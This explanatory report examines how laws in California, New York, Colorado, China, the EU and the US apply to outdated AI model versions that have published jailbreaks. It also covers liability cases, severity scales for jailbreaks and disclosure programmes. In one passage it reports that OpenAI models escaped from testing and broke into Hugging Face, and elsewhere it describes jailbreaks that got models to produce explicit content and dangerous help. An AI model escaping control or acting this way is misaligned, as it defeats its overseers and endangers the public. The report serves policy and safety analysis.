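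In September, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. These steps concern how the companies organise their safety work and set no rules for models already released. Auditors could still ask how a company handles jailbreaks in its old models, and the January standards would be a good place to require this check.

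### California's SB 53

California's law on the most advanced models, the first by a US state, took effect on 1 January 2026. Some of its duties apply when a developer releases a model, and others continue for as long as the developer has the model.

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. This duty ends once the report is published, so the developer does not have to revise it if someone discovers a jailbreak six months later.

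Large developers also have to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework explains how the company assesses catastrophic risks and guards against them, and the company must review it at least once a year. It applies to the developer's frontier models generally, so it still covers an old version after a newer one appears. Any developer of a frontier model must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them.

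The continuing duty depends on what the company writes in its own framework. If Anthropic promised in its framework to retest old versions whenever somebody published a serious jailbreak, ignoring one could cost the company up to $1 million per violation. Doing nothing might break no rule if the framework left old versions out of its testing plans. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning for this approach in *Trust but Verify*. AI changes quickly and companies have most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own precautions and collects evidence that could support stricter rules later.

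Developers have another continuing duty that could matter more for known jailbreaks: they must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models. A company could break this rule if it knew that a jailbreak made its old model give expert help with a biological weapon, but still told customers the model was safe against such misuse. It would have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Saying nothing would probably not count as a false statement.

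SB 53 does not exempt models released before 2026. If Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, is a frontier model, the law's rules on frameworks, incidents and false statements have applied to it since January 2026. Anthropic did not need to publish a transparency report for it under this law because it came out before then. Anthropic would have had to publish one for Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026.

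Both examples depend on how much computing power Anthropic used, because SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU threshold but well below California's. The most popular old open-weight models are therefore mostly outside SB 53. Companies that host other developers' models also have no duties under the law.

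The law also covers only a narrow set of dangers. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. This definition clearly excludes sexual role-play with Opus 4.6. It may also exclude a cyberattack in which a hacker jailbreaks a model and directs it personally, so SB 53 might not have covered the danger that worried the White House in June.

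The law is stricter than Anthropic's reasoning about Fable 5 in one respect. A developer can disregard the risk from information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a large general model like these. This exclusion doesn't apply just because an older or rival model gives the same dangerous answer.

Old versions could lose even this coverage as AI advances. By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model to match the most advanced models. If the legislature then raised the threshold, some older versions would no longer qualify. The legislature did acknowledge in the law that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

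Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked for a stronger law in August after its own models escaped from testing and broke into Hugging Face. Because the incident involved models being tested, any changes it prompts may do little about versions that customers have used for a year.

### New York's RAISE Act

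New York's law closely follows California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a replacement text in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

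The replacement text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. The word "operating" means it includes a model released years ago that is still running. A large developer also may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, which it must renew at least every two years.

The filing is mostly paperwork, rather than a licence that the state could refuse for a dangerous old version. The statement lists the company's name, addresses, main owners and contact people, but includes nothing about the model's safety. A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day.

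| Duty | When it applies | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Yes | Yes |
| Follow a published safety framework | Continuously, with a yearly review | Large developers | Large developers |
| Report critical safety incidents | Whenever one occurs | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Keep a disclosure statement on file | While the model operates in the state | No | Large developers |
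| Maximum fine for a large developer | Most violations of the duties above | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's law has no exemption for earlier models either. Anthropic will not have to publish a New York transparency report for Opus 4.6 unless it substantially modifies the model, but the continuing duties will apply from January if the model is over the computing threshold. They would also apply to Opus 4.5 for the three weeks before Anthropic retires it, and for longer if it stays on a partner cloud.

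Both laws leave it to developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A developer that retrained an old version to resist a jailbreak might therefore have to publish a new report, while one that only added a classifier probably would not. The reporting requirement is unlikely to discourage fixes, because developers can use the documentation they usually publish with a model as the report.

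A jailbreak on its own is not a critical safety incident in either state. The definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and other harm that has already happened, along with models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. New York's regulators can consider additional reporting requirements. They could use this power to ask developers, before anyone is hurt, which serious jailbreaks still work on the versions they offer.

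### Colorado's rules on chatbots and children

Colorado's new law comes much closer to addressing the harm in the Opus 4.6 case. The governor signed HB26-1263 on 29 May 2026, and Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the date its duties begin. Companies that operate conversational AI services will have to estimate users' ages using commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods. They must also tell minors when they are talking to an AI, and must not use rewards to encourage minors to spend more time with it. Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation* adds that the law protects minors from sexually explicit content and requires measures to prevent suicide.

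An earlier version of the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263* defined the operator, who carries these duties, as a person that "develops and makes publicly available" a conversational service. A later version defined the operator as an entity that makes the service publicly available or controls access to it. App stores and search engines are not operators merely because people can reach a chatbot through them.

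If the signed law kept the later wording, the duties fall mainly on the business that runs the chatbot. If a company sells a companion app built on Opus 4.6 through Anthropic's API, that company is the operator because it offers the service to the public, even though Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic is the operator of Claude.ai. It seems a stretch to say that Anthropic also controls access to the companion app because it could cut the company off. An automated summary by BillTrack50 (2026) lists an exception for applications meant primarily for developers, which might cover the API.

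The law applies to the service, whatever the age of the model it uses. From January, the companion app's owner will have to protect minors from explicit content, even if it chose Opus 4.6 long before the law passed. TechCrunch found that the model complied with direct requests for such content, so relying on its trained refusals would be unwise. The owner could add its own filter, keep minors out of role-play, or move to a newer version, but it cannot repair Opus 4.6 itself because only Anthropic can retrain the model.

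Putting this duty on the app's owner seems sensible, since the owner knows most about the app's users and can choose the model. But a small business may never have heard of the jailbreak, and Anthropic is best placed to warn it. The duty would work better if developers also had to tell customers which versions have known weaknesses.

### China's rules for public AI services

Chinese law imposes a more direct duty to fix models than any of these American laws does. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in effect since 15 August 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it and remove it. The provider must also correct the problem, for example by training the model further, and report it to the authorities. If users break the law with the service, the provider must warn them, restrict what they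 can do, or suspend or end their access.

The duty begins when the provider discovers the content, whatever the model's release date, so it applies to an old version for as long as the provider offers it. The duty is the same whether the model produced the illegal content after a jailbreak or in response to a direct request. A draft from April 2023 would have given providers three months to stop the model from producing the same content again. The final version sets no fixed deadline for retraining and allows other methods.

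The Measures are stronger than SB 53 in one way, because the provider must act without waiting for deaths or $1 billion in damage. But they serve political control as well as safety. Illegal content includes terrorism, obscenity and violence, but also material that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the country's image. A Chinese company might therefore retrain a model that criticised the government and give less attention to a jailbreak that produced malware.

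The Measures bind providers, meaning organisations or individuals that use generative AI to offer a service, including through an API. DeepSeek is a provider when it runs its own chatbot for people in mainland China. If another Chinese company downloads DeepSeek-R1 and builds a public chatbot with it, that company is the provider and has to correct what the chatbot produces. It could put a filter in front of the model or retrain its own copy. Article 14 does not require DeepSeek to fix the weights that others have downloaded.

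Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public within mainland China. It excludes companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. The Measures therefore don't apply to a German company running R1 for German customers or a hobbyist in Canada using it at home. They do cover foreign companies that serve people in mainland China, and Chinese regulators can have those companies' services blocked if they break the rules.

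DeepSeek could therefore correct R1 on its Chinese service, satisfy its regulator, and leave the old weights on Hugging Face unchanged. It could also publish the corrected weights, but people abroad would have little reason to install them if the correction only made the model avoid Chinese political topics. A correction that also closed a dangerous jailbreak would benefit users outside China only if DeepSeek chose to release the corrected weights and whoever ran the old copy chose to switch.

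## Who is liable when an outdated version causes harm

Fines under the AI Act or SB 53 go to governments, so people harmed by an outdated model usually have to sue for compensation. They can generally claim negligence, which requires showing that a company failed to take reasonable care, or product liability, which requires showing that its product was defective. In the EU, a product liability claim can succeed even if the company was careful. For either claim, they must also prove that they were harmed and that the carelessness or defect caused the harm.

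A published jailbreak makes it easier to prove that a developer was careless. The publication date shows when the developer could have known about the weakness, and reports like those the British researcher sent Anthropic about Opus 4.6 may show that the developer did know. If a newer version resists the jailbreak, a fix was probably possible. The developer could also have added a classifier or emailed its customers a warning.

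0DIN found working jailbreaks even for Fable 5 on its first day, so a court is unlikely to treat one jailbreak as proof of carelessness. Causation can be even harder to prove than carelessness. The injured person has to show that somebody used the old version to cause the harm, and there may be no record of the conversation if the business had zero data retention or ran a downloaded copy. The developer can also argue that the attacker would have got the same help from another model.

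### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product however it is supplied, including through a cloud service, and treats companies that develop AI systems as manufacturers. A manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective product even if it took reasonable care.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to property or data. Property used only for work is excluded, as is data with any professional use. If a criminal used a jailbroken model to write ransomware that destroyed someone's family photos, the owner could have a claim. Someone who lost savings to a scam would not, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. A teenager who drifted into sexual role-play could claim only if it caused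 a medically recognised psychological injury.

Under European Union product liability law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, which, according to the law's preamble, includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. A court could therefore expect a chatbot to resist a teenager who pushes it towards explicit content.

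It is less clear how well a model must resist a determined criminal. A court could compare the model to a kitchen knife, which isn't defective just because somebody can stab with it, or to a lock that opens with a well-known trick, which might be. The lock comparison is more likely if the developer advertises its model as hard to misuse, because courts also consider how a company presents its product.

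A newer, safer version does not by itself make the old one defective. Without this rule, developers would become liable for every earlier version each time they improved a model. A claimant can still cite the newer version alongside other evidence, such as a developer's decision to do nothing about a serious jailbreak for a year.

Developers that host their own models have fewer defences than makers of ordinary goods. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the product is defective because it lacks updates that were necessary for safety and within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to provide updates, but a developer that could have fixed a hosted version and didn't may have to pay for the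 resulting harm.

Another defence applies when nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. If the manufacturer still controls the product, that knowledge seems to include what was learned after release, so a developer could hardly use this defence once a jailbreak was public.

The directive also helps claimants get evidence. Someone with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure, which might produce the developer's internal tests or the emails in which a researcher reported the jailbreak. If the developer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. When a case is too technical for the claimant to prove fully, showing that a defect was likely may be enough for the court to presume one. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.

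A developer might still argue that the harm came from what the model wrote, since the directive doesn't treat information as a product. The claimant could answer that the complaint is about failed safeguards, which are part of the software. Courts will have to decide. In its *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), Wolf Theiss expects it will be some time before judgments clarify how the new rules work in practice.

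### Free software

The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity. A hobbyist who shares a model for free is therefore not liable under it, even if a company builds the model into a product it sells. In that case, the company is liable for the model's defects.

The position is less certain for a company like DeepSeek, which publishes weights for free but also runs a business. Supply can be commercial even when nobody pays. heise online's *Software providers beware* notes that the scope of the exclusion is still under discussion. Januschewsky (2026) suggests in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a business context probably matters more than a price of zero. Januschewsky is a software maker, not a lawyer, but this reading fits the directive's definitions. The licence for Meta's Llama 3.3 may be too restrictive for the model to qualify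 as free software.

### Which versions and countries the directive covers

The directive applies to products that first reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. The original text left out products launched on that day, an error the EU corrected in May. The old directive, from 1985, still covers earlier products, but lawyers disputed whether software was a product under that law.

GPT-4o, Opus 4.6 and other versions released before 9 December therefore probably stay under the old rules, even if they cause harm in 2028. However, each physical item has its own date, so a kettle made in 2027 to a 2020 design falls under the new rules. It is unclear how courts will apply this to a model that a developer released in 2025 and sells to a new customer in 2027.

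Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules. This probably shouldn't deter developers from fixing jailbreaks. Unless other product safety rules set a different test, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product in a way the manufacturer hadn't foreseen and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. A classifier that blocks a jailbreak would normally reduce the risk.

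Each EU country has to pass its own law to put the directive into effect, and many were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in August that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. Januschewsky found on 4 December that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament.

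Until a country passes a law implementing the directive, an injured person there has to rely on existing national rules, because a directive doesn't by itself let one private party sue another. Courts interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as they can.

### Defects, negligence and warnings in US law

US product liability is mostly state law. Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law by judges, lawyers and scholars at the American Law Institute. Under its test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product wasn't reasonably safe without it. For an old model, a claimant could propose the newer version or the old version with a better classifier as the alternative. The developer would reply that the newer version broke customers' software or that the classifier blocked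 too much legitimate work.

In federal courts, a claimant can't prove that a product was defective by citing a fix the company made after the injury. The rule doesn't cover a fix that already existed when the injury happened. Someone injured through Opus 4.6 in 2027 could therefore cite Opus 4.7, which came out long before.

Many states also recognise a duty to warn after a sale. The Restatement makes this depend on whether:

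- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk
- it can identify the people to warn and reasonably assume they don't already know
- a warning would reach them and they could act on it
- the risk is serious enough to justify the effort

A developer that sells access through an API can usually meet these conditions easily. It already emails customers about retirement dates, and it can't assume that small businesses have heard of the jailbreak. But an ordinary retirement notice probably wouldn't count as a warning. It tells customers that the model will stop working and what to use instead, which gives them no reason to switch before the deadline.

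The Restatement doesn't generally require sellers to recall products unless the government orders it or they start a recall themselves. California, however, lets people sue sellers for carelessly failing to recall or repair a product. The distinction may matter less for hosted models, because the developer supplies the model again with every request. A claimant could argue that the developer was still selling a product it knew to be dangerous.

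Product liability law applies only if a chatbot counts as a product, which US courts have not settled. The Restatement mainly covers physical goods, but extends to other things that people buy and use in a similar way. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother whose son had died by suicide pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial.

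If a chatbot is a service, the injured person can still claim negligence, but has to show that the company owed a duty of care. In a case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, and OpenAI disputes that it owed such a duty. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI told a federal court it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. The First Amendment's protection of free speech is another possible defence. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow argues it doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct.

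A published jailbreak would only partly weaken OpenAI's argument about knowledge. It would show that the company knew one way people could misuse the model, but not that it knew who would do so.

### The GPT-4o lawsuits

The lawsuits over GPT-4o concern its ordinary behaviour and safeguards that weakened during long conversations, not old versions with published jailbreaks. They still show how claimants try to hold a company liable for a particular version.

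In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. They blame the model's design, including its tendency to agree with users, and say OpenAI cut safety testing to about a week to launch the model before a Google product. They later alleged that OpenAI had also relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

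Seven more suits followed in California that November, four of them over suicides. In December, the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The estate alleges that GPT-4o reinforced the son's delusions about her and that Microsoft approved the model's release knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. Of these suits, this one is the most similar to a suit over an outdated version, because the victim had not used the model and one defendant was not its developer.

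OpenAI denies that it caused Raine's death. It told the court that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms, which forbid bypassing safeguards and require users under 18 to have a parent's permission. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents answer that he was using the product as OpenAI had designed it. A developer would probably make a similar argument about misuse if someone used a jailbreak and then harmed themselves.

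OpenAI's statements could help later claimants. On the day the Raines sued, the company acknowledged that the model's safety training could weaken in long conversations. It also said GPT-5 had reduced poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. Raine died before GPT-5 came out, so his parents can't argue that OpenAI should have moved him to it. Someone harmed that autumn might be able to make that argument, because by then OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying users while saying that a newer model handled such emergencies better.

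Retiring a version doesn't end claims over harm it has already caused. New suits were still arriving in late 2026, after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reported one in July from a man with bipolar disorder. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families suing OpenAI, announced three more negligence suits in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

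### A worked example

Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2027, and a German delivery company builds a customer-service chatbot on it. The chatbot can look up customers' addresses. By January 2029, somebody has published a jailbreak that gets this version to reveal private data, and a newer version resists it. The developer has told customers that it will retire the old version in March, but the delivery company hasn't switched. A man uses the jailbreak to get his former partner's new address, goes there and injures her.

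The attacker is liable, but may have no money. The table shows how exposed everyone else would probably be.

| Party | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery company | High: it chose the version and gave it the addresses | High: it also controlled the filters and updates |
| Developer | Moderate: it could have added a classifier or warned customers | Lower: depends on whether the release was commercial and whether it offered a fix |
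| Cloud host | Depends on whether it sold the model under its own name | Low if it only rented out the server |
| Repository | None | Low unless it supplied the model commercially |

The delivery company developed the chatbot and put its own name on it, so a German court could treat the company as the manufacturer. The company might argue that the chatbot is part of a delivery service, since the directive doesn't cover services as such. Even if that argument succeeded, the woman could bring an ordinary negligence claim. She could also claim under EU data protection law, because the company gave her address to a stranger.

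The developer could be liable too, as the manufacturer of a defective component. It would have a defence if it proved that the defect came from the chatbot's design. That defence seems strong here, because a better-designed chatbot would have checked the user's identity before giving the model access to an address, and the jailbreak would have achieved nothing. The defence would be much weaker if the model had given dangerous instructions learned in training.

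If the delivery company bought the model through a cloud service, the host's liability would depend on its role. A host that sells the model under its own brand counts as a manufacturer. One that brings an American developer's model into the EU may count as an importer and be liable in the same way. A host that merely distributes the model is liable only if nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU and the host fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

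The man's crime wouldn't reduce what a liable company owes the woman under the directive. If several companies are liable, she could claim the full amount from any one of them, which could then seek a share from the others. In the United States, a deliberate crime can break the legal link between a company's mistake and the injury, but usually not if the company should have guarded against that kind of crime. A published jailbreak for extracting private data makes such misuse easier to foresee.

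An American delivery company would also be the easiest party to hold liable, since it kept using the old version after a retirement notice and gave it access to every address. The developer's liability would depend on whether the court treated the model as a product and whether the developer had warned customers about the jailbreak. US law could be stricter on a cloud host than the directive is, because many states hold every commercial distributor of a defective product liable, although some protect sellers who did nothing wrong.

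Contract terms mostly affect which company ends up paying. A developer may cap its liability or require customers to cover its losses, but under the directive these terms can't limit the injured person's claim. In the United States, they probably wouldn't bind the woman either, because she never agreed to them. The delivery company did agree, so it might have to reimburse the developer for whatever the developer paid her.

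Similarly, the ignored retirement notice wouldn't reduce the woman's claim, because she knew nothing about it. The developer could use the notice against the delivery company when they divided the cost, though it would be far more useful if it had mentioned the jailbreak.

### The same case with an open-weight model

If the delivery company had downloaded the weights and run its own copy, it would have even less excuse, because it alone could have added a filter or switched to a newer version. The company would be liable for a defective model inside its chatbot even if the developer were exempt.

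In Europe, the developer would first argue that it had released the model outside commercial activity. If that failed, the court would have to decide whether the developer still controlled the model. Publishing a safer version could count as supplying an update, and so as keeping some control. But a manufacturer isn't liable for missing updates when it can't control whether they are installed. A developer that had published a fixed version and told people about it would therefore be in a much better position than one that had done neither.

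US law might put developers that require a login for downloads at a disadvantage. They may have a stronger duty to warn, while a developer that allows anonymous downloads can say that it had no way of reaching the delivery company. Posting a notice on the model's page would take almost no effort, though, and a court could reasonably expect at least that.

If somebody had removed the model's refusals before the delivery company downloaded it, the original developer could blame the alteration. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as a new manufacturer. A hobbyist who uploads an altered model for free would usually not be liable, which again leaves the company that chose to use the model as the one to sue.

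The repository is the hardest to sue. European Union lawmakers say that putting free software on an open repository doesn't count as supplying it unless this happens in the course of commercial activity. In the United States, a repository could invoke Section 230, which protects websites from many claims over material their users post, but it is uncertain whether that protection covers model weights. If a repository also ran the model for paying customers, a court would probably treat it as a host.

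## When a known jailbreak should oblige someone to act

A lawsuit can only follow an injury. A rule that made companies act earlier would have to separate serious jailbreaks from trivial ones, because testers can find at least one jailbreak for nearly every version on sale. Software engineers commonly rate the severity of flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). AI developers have no agreed equivalent, and in the dispute over Fable 5, the company and the government disagreed about how dangerous the same jailbreak was.

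### Anthropic's severity scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a scale it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic modelled it explicitly on CVSS. CJS applies only to jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Its levels are 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below.

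The assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get a level. The table's last column is an inference about how a published jailbreak ages, not part of Anthropic's draft.

| Axis | What earns a high score | Likely change with age |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output speeds up even experts, beyond what their existing tools allow | Falls as other tools catch up |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets and kinds of attack | Little change |
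| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the jailbreak into an attack takes little effort or skill with AI models | May rise as people refine it |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Full score once public |

If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0 regardless of the other three axes, even if it is public and easy to use. An assessor can raise the final level, for example when nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, but can't lower it below the calculated level.

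Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program. When the flaw became public in December 2021, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious, because no other tool could have found it. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output from the same model is level 0.

The Fable 5 jailbreak would probably also score low, because Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic was hardly neutral, since it drafted the scale just after arguing that this jailbreak was minor, but the reasoning is sound in this case.

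Other organisations have proposed similar scales. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, rates jailbreaks by how many kinds of request they work for, how dangerous the output is, how many people could reproduce them, and whether they work only in a single exchange or also in long conversations and agent work. 0DIN uses its own *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework*. In November, Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) reported a CVSS-style proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

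### Losing severity without a fix

An old jailbreak can fall from high to informational on Anthropic's scale without anybody fixing it. If a jailbreak of Opus 4.6 gave attackers unusual hacking help in February 2026, its score would have dropped as soon as other public tools offered the same help. A company could therefore shorten its list of unfixed jailbreaks in old versions by waiting for other tools to offer the same help.

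Anthropic's comparison with existing tools can also become circular, because those tools include other AI models. If those models give the dangerous answer only because their developers have left jailbreaks open, every developer can point to the others as a reason to do nothing. California's SB 53 avoids this by excluding what other foundation models can do from the test of whether information is already available.

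The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes two ways developers can measure risk. Using a fixed baseline gives consistent results but could hold back a careful company while its competitors use weaker safeguards. Comparing against whatever is currently available adapts to events but may let the accepted level of danger rise gradually, which the Forum calls "risk creep". The Forum regards the choice between them as unresolved.

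Most improvements in safety go into new models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for FAR.AI, Davies described tests at the UK AI Security Institute in which the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to seven hours over six months. An attacker can still jailbreak the old model in 10 minutes if it is available. Davies also found that a model's general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks, and concluded that resistance comes from engineering work. If so, an old version won't get safer unless somebody does that work for it too.

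A known jailbreak can also work on newer models. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers got past the new model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area FAR.AI tested.

### Harms that do not fade

Judging a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond other available models works badly when the user is the person harmed. If an old version writes explicit role-play for a 14-year-old, it adds no capability, because plenty of other models would write the same thing, but it is just as harmful to the child.

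Biological weapons are a harder case. If a model only repeats a standard textbook, it adds little, and a relative scale gives a reasonable answer. Log4Shell lost much of its value to attackers because defenders learned to detect it and could patch their software, but wider access to instructions for making a pathogen gives defenders no such benefit. A second model that gives the same help is another source, which remains available if somebody fixes the first.

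Anthropic's scale also gives most weight to help useful to experts. For biological weapons, help for novices may matter more, because novices far outnumber experts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, whose proposals for reporting jailbreaks appear below, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons.

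It would therefore make sense to judge routine hacking help against what is currently available and help with mass-casualty weapons against a fixed baseline. Harm to users needs a different measure, such as how likely an ordinary user is to encounter the content and how badly it could hurt them. The jailbreak that TechCrunch reproduced on Opus 4.6 would get no score on a scale that covers only cyber risks.

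### Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

In April 2025, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, published a vulnerability note, VU#667211, about two jailbreaks. One affected AI services from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and the other affected seven of the eight. Almost the same wording worked on each service. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but more dangerous because they affected so many services. It reported that various companies had changed their services to block the jailbreaks.

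DeepSeek replied that the confidential settings its model had appeared to reveal were hallucinations, so nothing had leaked. It considered this a "traditional jailbreak attack", not a vulnerability in the system's architecture, but it promised to keep improving the model's protection.

The text of CERT/CC's record lists DeepSeek among the affected companies, but the machine-readable section marks DeepSeek's products as not affected. A business that relies on software to scan such records could conclude that it had nothing to check.

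DeepSeek's distinction has some basis. Engineers can usually trace an ordinary software vulnerability to a particular mistake in the code, list the versions that contain it and remove it with a patch. A jailbreak may work only a third of the time, and there may be no single mistake to correct. Anthropic also acknowledges that software flaws are generally easier to find and fix.

But in both cases, a customer needs to know whether its version is affected and what it can do. The companies themselves sometimes use the broader meaning. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes an agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, and the Forum gives jailbreaks as an example. It seems more useful to count jailbreaks as vulnerabilities and record how often they work than to leave them out of the system.

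CERT/CC's note would have been little help to anyone using an old version. The centre warns that such notes mainly identify companies, not specific products. A business that had pinned a 2024 version of GPT-4o couldn't tell from the note whether that version was vulnerable, or whether OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT also applied to the API.

### Reporting a jailbreak

Researchers often have nowhere suitable to report a jailbreak. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability-reporting programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to discuss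 even a fixed jailbreak outside the programme without the company's consent.

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks, which it launched after the June dispute, is more open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, though. The programme also covers only Fable 5, so someone who finds a cyber jailbreak that works only on Opus 4.6 can't submit it.

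Google thinks disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies on reporting tools inside its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found no way to describe a jailbreak method or track a report. They also dispute that fixes must take so long, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples.

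Even a detailed report may achieve nothing. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The researcher who reported the Opus 4.6 jailbreak to Anthropic had a similar experience. Poor staffing may be the reason, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a worse possibility, that a company may prefer not to acknowledge a report because a written record that it knew about a danger could help an injured person prove negligence.

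They want developers to accept reports all year, publish how they grade severity, and limit non-disclosure agreements to the harmful outputs and full prompts. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies, and allow limited time for a fix before publication. CERT/CC already does this for software. In July 2026, researchers at several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, but it depends on developers choosing to take part.

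CNAS would give much of this work to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and decide when to make it public. Government testers could use classified knowledge to judge how severe a jailbreak is, but some researchers may be reluctant to send their work to an intelligence agency. An independent body would probably get more reports, while a government one would get developers to respond more easily.

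Testing each reported jailbreak on many models would especially help users of old versions, if the testers include those versions. At present, a developer can confirm that its newest model resists a jailbreak without checking the other models it sells.

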